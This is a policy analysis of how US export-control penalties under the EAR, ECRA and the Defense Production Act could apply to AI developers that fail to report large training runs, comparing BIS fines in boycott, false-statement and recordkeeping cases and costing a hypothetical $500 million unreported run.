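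Nobody could ship chips subject to the EAR to the company's overseas data centres, whether from the United States or from another foreign country. The company could not lawfully use chips already exported there, and nobody could lawfully repair them. Renting capacity from another company abroad might not help, because BIS could argue that the provider was helping the company gain "control" of exported chips. The provider could reply that a customer who sends work to a server does not control the hardware.

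Sharing technology with a foreign national can count as an export, so a denied company could not share technology subject to the EAR with foreign nationals, even if that technology normally needs no licence. It would have to keep foreign employees away from the technology or take them off that work. For a research laboratory with many foreign staff, this could be the most disruptive part of the order.

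A denial order's standard terms probably do not stop the company from buying a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Texas for use there, because the chip is entering the United States, not leaving it or moving between foreign countries. But BIS could treat a server assembled abroad from American parts as an exported item and forbid the company to buy it, even for a data centre in the United States. It could apply its reasoning from the Applied Materials case, where it decided that equipment begun in Massachusetts was still American after a Korean subsidiary had finished it.

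A denial order would leave most of the company's purely domestic work untouched. The company could buy American chips from an American seller for use in the United States, train models on them with American staff, and sell access to American customers. It could also rent domestic computing capacity, buy electricity and put up buildings. Suppliers would still need to check that nothing they sold to the company was going abroad, since a denial order covers some domestic transactions when an export will follow.

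A developer that concealed a domestic training run could therefore finish the run under a denial order and sell the resulting model at home. The order would hurt the developer's foreign business but would not stop the training that the government had wanted to know about. BIS could not solve this with a broader order, because its regulations provide for non-standard orders only if they are narrower than the standard one. Other agencies could add pressure. The Defense Department, for example, can suspend a company from government contracts over export violations, which would reduce its domestic revenue.

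## Fines for missing or false reports under existing export rules

The EAR already requires companies to file some reports, and BIS fines them when they don't. In five settlements since 2023, all for unreported boycott requests, companies paid between $3,375 and $3,750 for each missing report, or about 1 percent of the fixed cap. BIS has imposed far larger fines for false statements, and in at least two cases it appears to have imposed the full cap.

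### The duty to report boycott requests

Part 760 of the EAR limits American companies' compliance with foreign boycotts of friendly countries. It implements the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018, which is part of ECRA, and applies mainly to the Arab League's boycott of Israel. For example, a customer in Qatar might include a clause in its purchase orders barring goods of Israeli origin.

A company that receives such a request generally has to report it to BIS's Office of Antiboycott Compliance, even if it refuses the request. The duty also covers foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls. According to BIS (2023), a company in the United States must report by the end of the month after the calendar quarter in which it received the request, and a company abroad gets one more month. Companies use one form for a single request and another for several requests from the same quarter. Since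 July 2023 they have also had to name the requester, and BIS uses this information to publish a list of requesters as a warning to others.

Like the compute report BIS proposed in 2024, this report is quarterly and covers conduct that may be lawful. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,166 reported requests, of which only 82 asked for something the rules prohibit and 2,002 fell within exceptions that let the company comply.

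### Separate penalty guidelines

The base penalty matrix does not apply to boycott cases. They come under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 766*, which sorts violations into three categories:

- **Category A** includes refusing to do business because of a boycott, discriminating against Americans by race, religion, sex or national origin, and evading the rules.
- **Category B** includes giving a boycotting customer information about business with the boycotted country, and failing to keep required records.
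- **Category C** contains only one violation, failing to report a request on time.

BIS considers failure to report a boycott request the least serious violation of its antiboycott rules, and may respond with only a warning letter. It treats poor recordkeeping as more serious, perhaps because investigators can still use a company's records to reconstruct a request it didn't report.

The supplement doesn't give a dollar amount for any category, only old maximums of $11,000 and $50,000 per violation that BIS has not updated. The actual maximum is the same as for an illegal export. Within that limit, BIS weighs several factors, giving "great weight" to four. Self-disclosure and an effective compliance programme reduce the penalty, while concealment and serious disregard for the rules increase it. BIS's examples of serious disregard include treating possible penalties as a cost of doing business.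 BIS is also more likely to seek a denial order if the company knew it was breaking the rules.

BIS toughened its antiboycott enforcement policy in October 2022. In *Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Enhanced Enforcement of the Antiboycott Rules* (2022), it said it would start from the maximum penalty in Category A cases and raise penalties in the other two categories. It also began requiring companies to admit what they had done in order to settle, and promised to pay more attention to foreign subsidiaries.

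It did not say how much larger the fine for a missing report would be, but an earlier case gives a rough idea. FreightWaves' *Companies assessed U.S. antiboycott fines* reported that Rexnord, a Milwaukee manufacturer, agreed in 2011 to pay $8,000 for four missing reports and a more serious violation, so each missing report accounted for at most $2,000. The lowest fine per missing report since the change is $3,375, at least two-thirds more.

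### Five settlements over missing reports

BIS (2023) called its settlement with Regal Beloit FZE, an American company's Dubai subsidiary, the first major action under the tougher policy. A Saudi customer had asked the subsidiary 84 times not to supply Israeli goods, and the subsidiary reported none of the requests. Later that year, Pratt & Whitney Component Solutions settled a case involving 13 requests from Qatar Airways.

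The next two cases were similar. BIS fined the rail technology company Wabtec for not reporting requests from a customer in Pakistan (BIS, 2024), and the data storage company Quantum for not reporting requests from a distributor in the United Arab Emirates (BIS, 2024). The most recent of the five cases involved MAAG Gala, which sold spare parts to a customer in Qatar. Gibson Dunn's *Antiboycott Compliance Enters a New Enforcement Era* (2026) describes that settlement and three others from the same year. In all five cases below, missing reports were the only charge, and the company disclosed the violations itself.

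| Company | Date | Missing reports | Fine | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regal Beloit FZE | May 2023 | 84 | $283,500 | $3,375 |
| Pratt & Whitney Component Solutions | September 2023 | 13 | $48,750 | $3,750 |
| Wabtec | January 2024 | 43 | $153,175 | $3,562 |
| Quantum | September 2024 | 45 | $151,875 | $3,375 |
| MAAG Gala | June 2026 | 18 | $67,500 | $3,750 |
| All five | | 203 | $704,800 | $3,472 |

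The averages are so close that BIS is probably using a standard rate. Gibson Dunn found that $3,750 for each missing report and $20,500 for each item of prohibited information reproduce all four 2026 fines exactly. Matthew Axelrod, who co-wrote the firm's analysis, ran BIS enforcement when the agency toughened its policy, but the firm presents the figures only as a pattern it has observed. The earlier fines also fit if BIS sometimes gave a small discount. Regal Beloit and Quantum paid exactly 10 percent less than $3,750 per report, and Wabtec's total is within $13 of what it would owe with a 5 percent discount.

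BIS counts each unreported request as a violation, not each missing form. Quantum received its 45 requests over six calendar quarters, so six quarterly forms might have covered them all. At the same fine per violation, Quantum would have paid $20,250 for six missing forms instead of $151,875. If BIS treated compute reports the same way, a developer that skipped one quarterly report could face a separate charge for every training run and cluster it should have listed.

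A flat fine can be harsher than the general formula. MAAG Gala paid $67,500, about 59 percent of the roughly $115,000 its 18 orders were worth. Under the base penalty matrix, the base penalty for a non-egregious, disclosed case of that size would have been at most $57,500. A flat fine can also be applied when there is no sale to value.

### False statements

BIS has fined companies much more heavily for lying to it. In 2021 it settled with VTA Telecom, a California company that had given false information to BIS and other agencies in connection with licence applications and other export activities. VTA wanted to conceal that some of its exports were for defence purposes. BIS (2021) called the violations egregious and fined the company $1,869,372, of which it suspended $200,000. The announcement describes false statements but no illegal export.

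VTA's fine was exactly six times $311,562, the fixed cap per violation in 2021 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so BIS probably charged six violations at the full cap. That act set the maximum penalty because VTA's conduct dated from 2015 and 2016, before ECRA.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described another case, in which a company agreed to pay a fine of $307,922, the same act's cap for a single violation in 2020. The company had asked the government to decide which agency's export rules covered its product. Officials worried that buyers might adapt the product for dangerous uses. The company repeatedly assured them that it had developed an anti-tamper system, but it had never got the system to work. The case shows that BIS can impose a six-figure fine for a false assurance about a safeguard, and an AI developer could make a similar false statement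 about the security of its models.

In other cases BIS charged a false statement together with an illegal export. First Call International, a Texas exporter, shipped goods under a licence exception without first getting the signed customer statement that the exception required. When BIS asked for the statement, First Call told its British customer to backdate one and then sent it to the agency. BIS (2024) announced a fine of $439,992, which also covered unlicensed exports of military aircraft parts to Malaysia and South Korea. Because of First Call's poor finances, the company paid $75,000 and BIS suspended the other $364,992, the same amount as the fixed cap for 2024. BIS did not say how much of the fine was for the backdated document.

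Some cases of this kind settle well below the cap. BIS (2021) settled with the exporter Julian Demurjian for $540,000, partly suspended, over seven violations involving false or misleading export information about shipments connected with Russia. That is about $77,000 per violation, roughly a quarter of the cap at the time but 20 times the fine for not reporting a boycott request.

### Missing records and inaccurate export filings

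Exporters must keep records of their shipments for five years. For many shipments, including most worth more than $2,500, they must also file Electronic Export Information, a declaration to the government of the shipment's contents and value.

M&M Wireless, a New York electronics shop, broke both rules. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) alleges that the shop understated four shipments to Dubai. It declared one as 134 items, but inspectors found about 600. It declared another at $65,700, but customs officials appraised it at $462,670. When BIS subpoenaed the records for 90 other exports, the shop's lawyer replied that no such records existed. BIS charged the shop with four false statements and 90 recordkeeping failures, but not with any illegal export.

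At the fixed cap, the maximum fine for those 94 violations was more than $34 million. BIS imposed no fine and settled for compliance training and a three-year suspended denial order. But customs had fined the shop $5.4 million and made it forfeit more than $460,000, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Settlement Reveals $5.4M Fine on Electronics Store for EEI, Record-Keeping Violations* (2024). BIS may have thought the shop had paid enough.

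BIS's schedule of violations in that case lists the declared value of the export each missing record concerned. The 90 exports total about $4.6 million. BIS can therefore attach a transaction value to a paperwork violation when the paperwork describes a sale. It would have no such figure for records of a training run a developer carried out for itself.

More often, recordkeeping charges accompany illegal exports, so it is hard to tell how much of a fine is for the recordkeeping failures. 3D Systems, a maker of 3D printers, paid BIS $2.7 million for 19 violations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Fines 3D Printing Company for Illegal Tech Exports, Including to China* (2024). Some were recordkeeping failures, but others were illegal exports of aerospace technology to China and controlled designs to Germany.

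In two cases involving export filings, BIS also penalized the shipments and did not say how much it would have charged for the filing alone. Haas Automation, which makes computer-controlled machine tools, agreed in January 2025 to a $1.5 million fine for filing inaccurate export information and helping ship $29,254 worth of parts to listed companies in Russia and China. LuminUltra agreed to pay $685,051 for making one false statement in an export filing and illegally exporting testing equipment worth $33,661 that it knew was going to Iran. That is more than 20 times the value of the goods and 91 percent of the maximum for two violations.

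BIS has also punished a company that filed no export information. Scott Communications tried to send communications equipment to Iran through a third country, did not keep proper records, and then misled federal agents. BIS imposed a 20-year denial order, according to Iran Watch's *BIS Imposes 20 Year Denial Order for Alleged Attempted Unauthorized Export*. Most of that penalty was presumably for the attempted export and the lies to investigators.

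### Which failures count as minor

The 2024 rule's lenient track for "minor or technical" violations covers immaterial errors in export filings and accidental losses of records. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets companies group these violations and disclose them together each quarter.

M&M Wireless's violations would not have qualified as minor, since it understated the value of one shipment by 86 percent and had no records. A deliberate lie to BIS can't be minor either, because wilfulness and concealment are aggravating factors. Unreported boycott requests fall outside the rule because they have their own disclosure procedure.

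For kinds of missing report that BIS does not include in its examples, whether the violation is minor depends mostly on why the company didn't file. The regulation defines a minor violation as one with none of the aggravating factors in Factor A, which concerns wilful or reckless conduct. The definition does not mention Factor C, which covers harm to national security. If compute reports came under this rule, a developer that missed a deadline through an honest mistake could argue that its violation was minor, however important the training run was. BIS could reply that, under its own explanation of the rule, a violation with any aggravating factor, including harm, is not minor.

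### Whether BIS would treat a compute report the same way

The boycott cases suggest that BIS imposes small fines for missing reports. Regal Beloit paid $283,500 when the maximum for its 84 violations was at least $29.7 million. The average fine per missing report is probably lower than $3,472, because the settlements exclude companies that received only a warning letter. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS collected one boycott settlement, of $44,750, while its other administrative fines came to $108 million.

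MAAG Gala's reports concerned small commercial orders, but that probably doesn't explain the fines. BIS appears to have imposed nearly the same fine per report in every case, whatever the customer was buying. Gibson Dunn also points out that three of the 2026 cases involved goods for display at trade shows, with no sale, and that the value of those goods did not affect the penalty.

The fines were low largely because of the kind of violation and how the companies behaved. BIS puts missing boycott reports in its least serious category, and companies could lawfully accept most of the requests they report. All five companies also voluntarily disclosed their violations and cooperated. The settlements therefore don't show what BIS would charge a company that deliberately withheld a report and did not come forward.

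The $3,750 penalty would not bind BIS, because Supplement No. 2 applies only to boycott violations. A missing or false compute report under the EAR would fall under the general guidelines unless BIS wrote new ones. The statutory maximum for one missing report is already about 100 times what BIS charges in boycott cases, and the VTA settlement suggests that BIS will charge the maximum when a company misleads it about something with military significance. BIS could argue that a developer that hid a training run was more like VTA than MAAG Gala.

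VTA's case differs from that of a developer that files nothing, because VTA made a false statement. If BIS fined companies a few thousand dollars for a missing report and several hundred thousand for a false one, a developer with something to hide would do better to file nothing. To remove that incentive, BIS would have to treat a deliberate failure to file as seriously as a lie, either by charging it as concealment or by finding the case egregious. It has not done so in any of these settlements. The ZTE case comes closest, since BIS activated the company's denial order partly because ZTE had not corrected an earlier letter, but ZTE had lied in that letter and was already on probation.

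The settlements are even less informative about whether BIS would discover an unreported training run, since BIS learned of the violations from the companies in all five boycott cases. BIS can also check boycott reports against companies' annual tax returns, which must tell the Treasury about boycott requests. Gibson Dunn warns that discrepancies between the two filings are easy to spot. For compute reports, BIS would need a comparable second source, such as records of chip sales or electricity use.

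## The 2024 proposal to make AI developers report to BIS

BIS never finalised the reporting rule it proposed on 11 September 2024, but the draft specifies what a developer would have had to report and when, so it is a good guide to what would count as a missing compute report.

### Who would have reported, and what

The proposed reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States (Federal Register, 2024). Universities could have had to report too, because the duty was not limited to businesses. A developer could not have avoided reporting by training a model at a foreign branch, but it might have done so by using a subsidiary formed and located abroad, because the proposal, unlike the boycott rules, did not mention foreign subsidiaries.

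Either of two activities would have triggered the duty:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster whose machines are networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and which can theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at that threshold needs roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured at the 16-bit precision common in training. It could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of that speed. A developer could therefore start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly notices. To catch such runs, BIS wanted each notice to cover the following six months as well, so a notice due on 15 April would have included everything planned until 15 October.

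| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of reportable activities, including planned ones | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer BIS's questions about them | 30 days after receiving the questions |
| Resubmit an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points it out |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 days, unless BIS allows longer |
| Confirm that there is nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

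The notice could have been a short email. BIS would then have asked about the training work and how the developer protected it from sophisticated attackers. It would have asked who held the model's weights and how they secured them, and for the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous capabilities. It could also have asked about anything else relevant to national security or the model's safety.

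The proposed reporting system therefore depended almost entirely on the developer's first email. BIS would have sent its questions only after receiving that email, so a developer could have hidden a training run by sending nothing, without ever having to lie about its security or test results.

BIS also left unclear what counts as one run. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including the initial training and later fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add up the operations used in each stage. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in each of two stages could have claimed two runs, both below the threshold, while BIS could have argued that the stages were one run because they trained the same model.

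### What became of the proposal

The proposal carried out President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains. BIS started with a mandatory survey in January 2024. Major developers and computing providers had answered it by the time BIS proposed the rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024).

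President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025). The proposed rule would have added section 702.7 to BIS's regulations on industrial surveys, but in August 2026 those regulations (*15 CFR Part 702*) still ended at section 702.6.

The revocation ended the instruction for BIS to collect the reports, but BIS still has the power to do so under the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. While the Act is in force, BIS could send developers another mandatory survey without finalising the 2024 rule. However, Part 702 obliges only those who receive a survey to answer, so a survey would miss a training run by a developer that BIS had not thought to ask. The 2024 rule would have required any developer above the threshold to report without being asked.

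### Why ECRA's fines would not have applied

The export-control penalties in section 4819 would not have applied to a developer that failed to report, because the proposal was based on the Defense Production Act. That Act lets the government demand information from American companies to assess whether industry can support the national defence, so BIS presented the reports as a study of the defence industry. It argued that makers of military aircraft and signals-intelligence equipment were coming to depend on AI, and that the government had to know whether the models they might use were available, reliable and secure.

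Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, anyone who wilfully fails to file a report required by the Defense Production Act can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September, but the U.S. Congress extended them to 11 December 2026. They will expire then unless Congress extends them again.

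BIS cannot itself impose a fine under its survey rules. If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and if the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a court to order it to comply. This could work well against a developer that openly refuses to report, because a court can keep increasing the pressure until the developer complies. It would not work against a developer that BIS does not suspect of failing to report, and an honest mistake carries no penalty. Under ECRA, BIS could fine a developer for a missing report without going to court or proving that the failure was wilful.

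Any reporting rule also has to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act. The government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a federal request for information covered by that law unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for industrial surveys. A compute report under ECRA would probably need a new number, and without one, a developer could use its absence as a defence.

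### Reports as a condition of exporting chips

The simplest way to bring compute reports under ECRA is to attach them to exports that BIS already controls. A company that wants to ship advanced chips abroad generally needs a licence or must qualify for an exception, and BIS can require reports as a condition of either. If the company fails to report, it has broken an export rule and section 4819 applies.

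BIS already requires reporting on a small scale, such as the shipment reports in its November 2026 rule. A 2023 BIS exception also required exporters to notify the agency before sending certain chips to China. When BIS changed its chip export policy in 2025, Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised that the older rules remained in effect. Neither duty covers what the buyer trains on the chips.

The more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, capped the number of chips that most countries could receive. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS could raise the caps for providers that met strong security standards and agreed to strict reporting. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, companies were supposed to comply by 15 May 2025, but that month the head of BIS told its enforcement officials not to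 enforce the rule.

The Commerce Department then drafted a replacement whose terms depended on the amount of computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the tier for modest shipments covered up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even this tier could come with strict compliance requirements, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The department withdrew the draft in March 2026. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security.

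BIS could learn a lot about American companies' clusters abroad through export conditions of this kind. If a developer needed a licence to equip a data centre in Malaysia, BIS could require it to report every large model it trained there. The conditions would not cover a training run in the United States on chips that never left the country, because it would not require an export licence.

BIS could try to get round this by making the Malaysian licence conditional on reports about all of the developer's training, including runs in the United States. The developer would have accepted the condition in exchange for the licence, so failing to report a domestic run would arguably be a breach. The developer could object that its training in Texas is unrelated to a shipment to Malaysia. Even if BIS won that argument, the condition would bind only developers that wanted to export chips, so a developer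 that built all its data centres in the United States would not have to accept it.

Export controls on model weights would come closer to covering domestic training. The Diffusion Rule included the first such controls, with a threshold based on the computing power used to train the model. If BIS revived them, it could require a developer that trained a model in Texas to report on the training run before exporting the weights to servers in Europe. But the developer would not have to report until it was about to export the weights, perhaps months after training had finished. It could avoid reporting by serving its European customers from American servers.

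### Americans' activities and foreign cloud customers

ECRA also gives BIS power over some activities by Americans that involve no export, but only those connected with certain subjects, including nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services. BIS drew on related rules in May 2025, when it warned that a company could need a licence, or face penalties, if it knew that its chips would be used to train AI models for weapons programmes or military intelligence in countries such as China. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes these rules as "catch-all" controls.

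BIS could require Americans who help such customers with training to report it. It would be much harder for BIS to extend that duty to a developer that trains a commercial model for itself. BIS could argue that a sufficiently capable model is connected with weapons whatever its developer intends, and its 2024 proposal raised the concern that models might help non-experts make biological weapons. The developer would reply that Congress gave BIS power over activities relating to specific weapons, and that nearly all users of a general-purpose model use it for something else. The developer has the better argument, at least until tests show that its model could help non-experts make such weapons.

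BIS could more easily enforce reporting about foreign customers of American cloud providers. In January 2024 it proposed that the providers verify these customers' identities and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. BIS based the proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency law behind its earlier export fines. That law also allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. The November 2026 controls on remote access give BIS a basis for imposing a similar duty under ECRA. A rental contract has a price, so if a provider did not report, BIS would have a transaction value from which to calculate the fine.

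That duty would cover a Chinese or French company that rented American chips, but not an American developer training a model in the United States, whether it owned or rented the chips.

### A statute that borrows the export penalties

Congress could cover domestic training directly. The boycott reports are a precedent, because ECRA already penalizes companies that fail to file them, even if they ship nothing.

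If Congress added compute reports to ECRA in the same way, BIS could enforce them with its existing investigators, settlement procedures, denial orders and fines. A separate law that copied only the fines would not let BIS issue denial orders for reporting violations. This choice could matter more to a large developer than the size of the fine.

Copying "twice the value of the transaction" unchanged would be a mistake, since a domestic training run may involve no transaction. Congress could instead base the fine on something every training run has, such as a cost, or charge for each day the report is late.

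### Federal proposals since 2025

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS had proposed, but they would answer to the Energy Department instead of BIS. They would have to take part in a testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, so after 90 days it would owe at least $90 million, about 240 times ECRA's fixed cap for one violation.

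The bill's penalty does not depend on a sale, so it avoids the main weakness of the export formula. It also grows each day until the developer complies, whereas a single fine gives the developer no further reason to report once it has paid. But the Energy Department would have to know about a developer before it could ask for anything, and a daily fine would not deter a developer that expects to stay hidden.

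The White House has considered having AI developers report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) instead of BIS. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, aimed mainly at state AI laws, that told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The order did not specify a penalty. ECRA's penalty formula also would not suit the disclosures that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed, because a company's use of AI in its own research has no sale price.

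Other bills would change existing laws without requiring developers to report training runs. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise the fines for export violations. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Defense Production Act by five years and amend it. Until Congress passes a long extension, the Act is a poor foundation for a permanent reporting system. In December 2025 Congress moved its expiry from January to September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In early September the president signed a stopgap budget law that extended it again, to 11 December, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, called another stopgap the most likely outcome,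 and Congress could use it to extend the Act for a few more months.

### Whether BIS should receive the reports

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports, and asked for annual ones to reduce the burden. BIS expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds at first, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is trivial for any company that can afford a reportable training run. With annual reports, a developer could plan, train and release a model before its next report was due, unless BIS required it to report plans much further ahead. The Chamber's objection is stronger against the detailed questions, which BIS could ask once a year while still requiring a short notice every quarter.

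Secrecy is a more serious problem. BIS would hold descriptions of how every leading American developer protects its model weights, which would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. BIS recognised that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Its survey rules treat every answer as confidential, and an official who wilfully discloses one can go to prison. Those rules apply only to information collected under the Defense Production Act, so compute reports would need equivalent protection if they were required under ECRA instead.

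Developers may also be wary of confiding in the agency that licenses their exports and investigates their violations. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, pointed to the agency's long history of surveying the defence industry. That experience is relevant, but BIS gained it under a law that doesn't let it fine anyone. If a wrong answer could lead to an ECRA penalty, developers would probably have their lawyers write the answers, and BIS would learn less from them. One solution would be to reserve heavy penalties for hiding a run or lying about it, and to let developers correct honest mistakes without a fine.

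BIS would also depend heavily on developers to identify themselves. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a submission from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended letting individual employees and outsiders report voluntarily. A large training run involves many people, and any of them could tell BIS if their employer had concealed it. Voluntary reports would be a useful addition whichever agency received them.

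BIS's recent record is another reason for doubt. Its reporting proposal stalled after a change of president, it abandoned the Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply, and the Commerce Department withdrew the replacement before publishing it. A developer facing a new BIS reporting rule might reasonably wait to see whether it lasts before spending much on compliance. The developer would have less reason to wait if Congress had put the duty in a statute, which neither BIS nor a new president could repeal alone.

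## Applying the export formula to an unreported training run

Suppose Congress extends section 4819 to compute reports without changing its wording. A developer then spends $500 million on computing for one training run and misses all four quarterly reports that should have mentioned it. The maximum fine could be about $1.5 million or several billion dollars, depending on what BIS may treat as "the transaction that is the basis of the violation" and how it counts violations.

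The thresholds and deadlines in this hypothetical come from the rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The run lasts from early August to mid-November. The developer should have reported it as a planned run in April and July, as ongoing in October, and as completed in January.

### What $500 million buys

Developers already spend about this much on a single run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train. It got that figure by multiplying 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip use by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It reached the same figure by adding the cost of electricity to an estimate of the value the chips lost during the run. Both calculations rely on xAI's public statements about its computing, which are often vague, so the estimate is uncertain even though the two methods agree.

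More recent estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A sum of $500 million is no longer extraordinary for a leading developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

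At $2 an hour per chip, $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours. If the chips run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they perform about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the proposed reporting threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 104 days to perform them.

The final run is only part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at two smaller Chinese companies. At OpenAI's ratio, the hypothetical developer would have spent about $5 billion in all, mostly on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. BIS might want to count that spending too, since the final run depended on it. But the developer had to report only runs above the threshold, so it could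 fairly object to a fine based on smaller experiments.

### If there is no transaction

Because there is no transaction to value, the maximum penalty is four times the fixed cap, or $1,497,896. That is 0.3 percent of what the developer spent on computing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $1.5 million every 12 minutes.

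BIS could start near that figure only if it found the case egregious; otherwise the base penalty would be zero. If BIS instead applied its usual penalty for an unreported boycott request, the developer would owe $15,000.

The U.S. Code gives the developer a good argument that no transaction exists. Paragraph (G) of section 4819 forbids anyone to "engage in any transaction or take any other action" with intent to evade the rules. Congress therefore distinguished transactions from other actions, and it mentioned only transactions in the clause on fines. Training a model on one's own chips is an action, and deciding not to report the run is at most another. BIS could still impose a fine up to the fixed cap. It seems to have taken this approach in the Cadence case, when it left the value column blank for software downloads by listed companies.

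BIS could argue that Congress must have wanted a meaningful penalty when it extended section 4819 to compute reports, and that $374,474 per report is too small to be one. That is a weak reason to read "transaction" as covering something that isn't a transaction, though it is a reason for Congress to change the wording.

### The computing contract

If the developer rented its computing from a cloud provider, the contract at least has a price. For a $500 million contract, the maximum penalty would be twice the price, or $1 billion. If BIS applied the full contract price to each of the four missing reports, the maximum would be $4 billion.

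BIS could argue that the cloud contract is the transaction the developer should have reported. Cloud providers issue invoices, which are BIS's usual evidence of value, and when American items are leased, BIS generally uses the value of the lease. In the M&M Wireless case, BIS listed the value of the export behind each missing record, although it did not charge the shop with any illegal export. So a lawful cloud contract can still be the basis of a violation.

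The hypothetical developer's better argument is that its duty to report arose from training the model, not from the contract. The proposed threshold depended on the number of operations, so a developer that received the same computing as a gift would have owed the same report. M&M Wireless, by contrast, had to keep records because it exported goods.

The contract is a much stronger basis for a penalty when the customer is foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that Americans may in some circumstances need permission to perform a contract or service that they know may help train AI models for companies headquartered in China. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would treat giving a foreign person remote access to controlled chips as an export, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). In either case the government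 regulates the provider's transaction with its customer, so the price of that transaction is an obvious starting point, but an American company training a model at home has no such transaction.

Even if a court accepted the contract as the transaction, its price would be an erratic basis for a fine. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on a chip of this kind costs between $1.50 and $3.00. The same 250 million hours could cost anywhere from $375 million to $750 million, so the maximum fine for identical conduct could range from $750 million to $1.5 billion. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors that computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, so a developer that rented on short notice would face a larger maximum fine than one that had booked years ahead.

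Long contracts create the opposite problem. If the developer did the run under a five-year, $20 billion agreement, doubling the full price would give a maximum penalty of $40 billion for one missing report. BIS would have to work out how much of the agreement was for the run, and its definition of transaction value doesn't explain how.

The maximum penalty would depend most on whether the developer rented or owned its chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing in 2024, so any run it did that year would have involved a rental contract. xAI trained Grok 4 on its own cluster in Memphis. Epoch could still estimate the cost of that run from the chips' loss in value, but nobody paid that amount to anyone. BIS can fall back on market value only for items, which in the export rules means goods, software and technology, not hours of computing. For hiding the same run,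 a developer that rented could therefore face a maximum of $1 billion per violation, while one that owned its chips could face a maximum of $374,474.

### Seagate's and Applied Materials' ratios

If BIS accepted $500 million as the transaction value and counted it once, Seagate's 27 percent rate would give a fine of $135 million, and Applied Materials' 200 percent rate would give $1 billion.

These figures show what BIS could do with a transaction value that large, but they aren't a forecast. Seagate received the $1.1 billion because it broke the rules, so BIS could compare the fine with the profit. The developer's $500 million is an expense it would have had even if it had filed every report on time. A fine of $135 million might be hundreds of times what the developer gained by not reporting, or only a fraction of it.

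The ratios also give very different results if there is no transaction. Seagate paid about 13 percent of its statutory maximum, and the same share here would be about $200,000. Applied Materials paid its full maximum, which here would be $1.5 million.

### The price of the chips

A developer that owns its cluster had to buy the chips, and the formula could be applied to that purchase. If it paid $3 billion for 100,000 chips, including servers and networking, the maximum penalty would be twice that, or $6 billion, for one violation and $24 billion for four.

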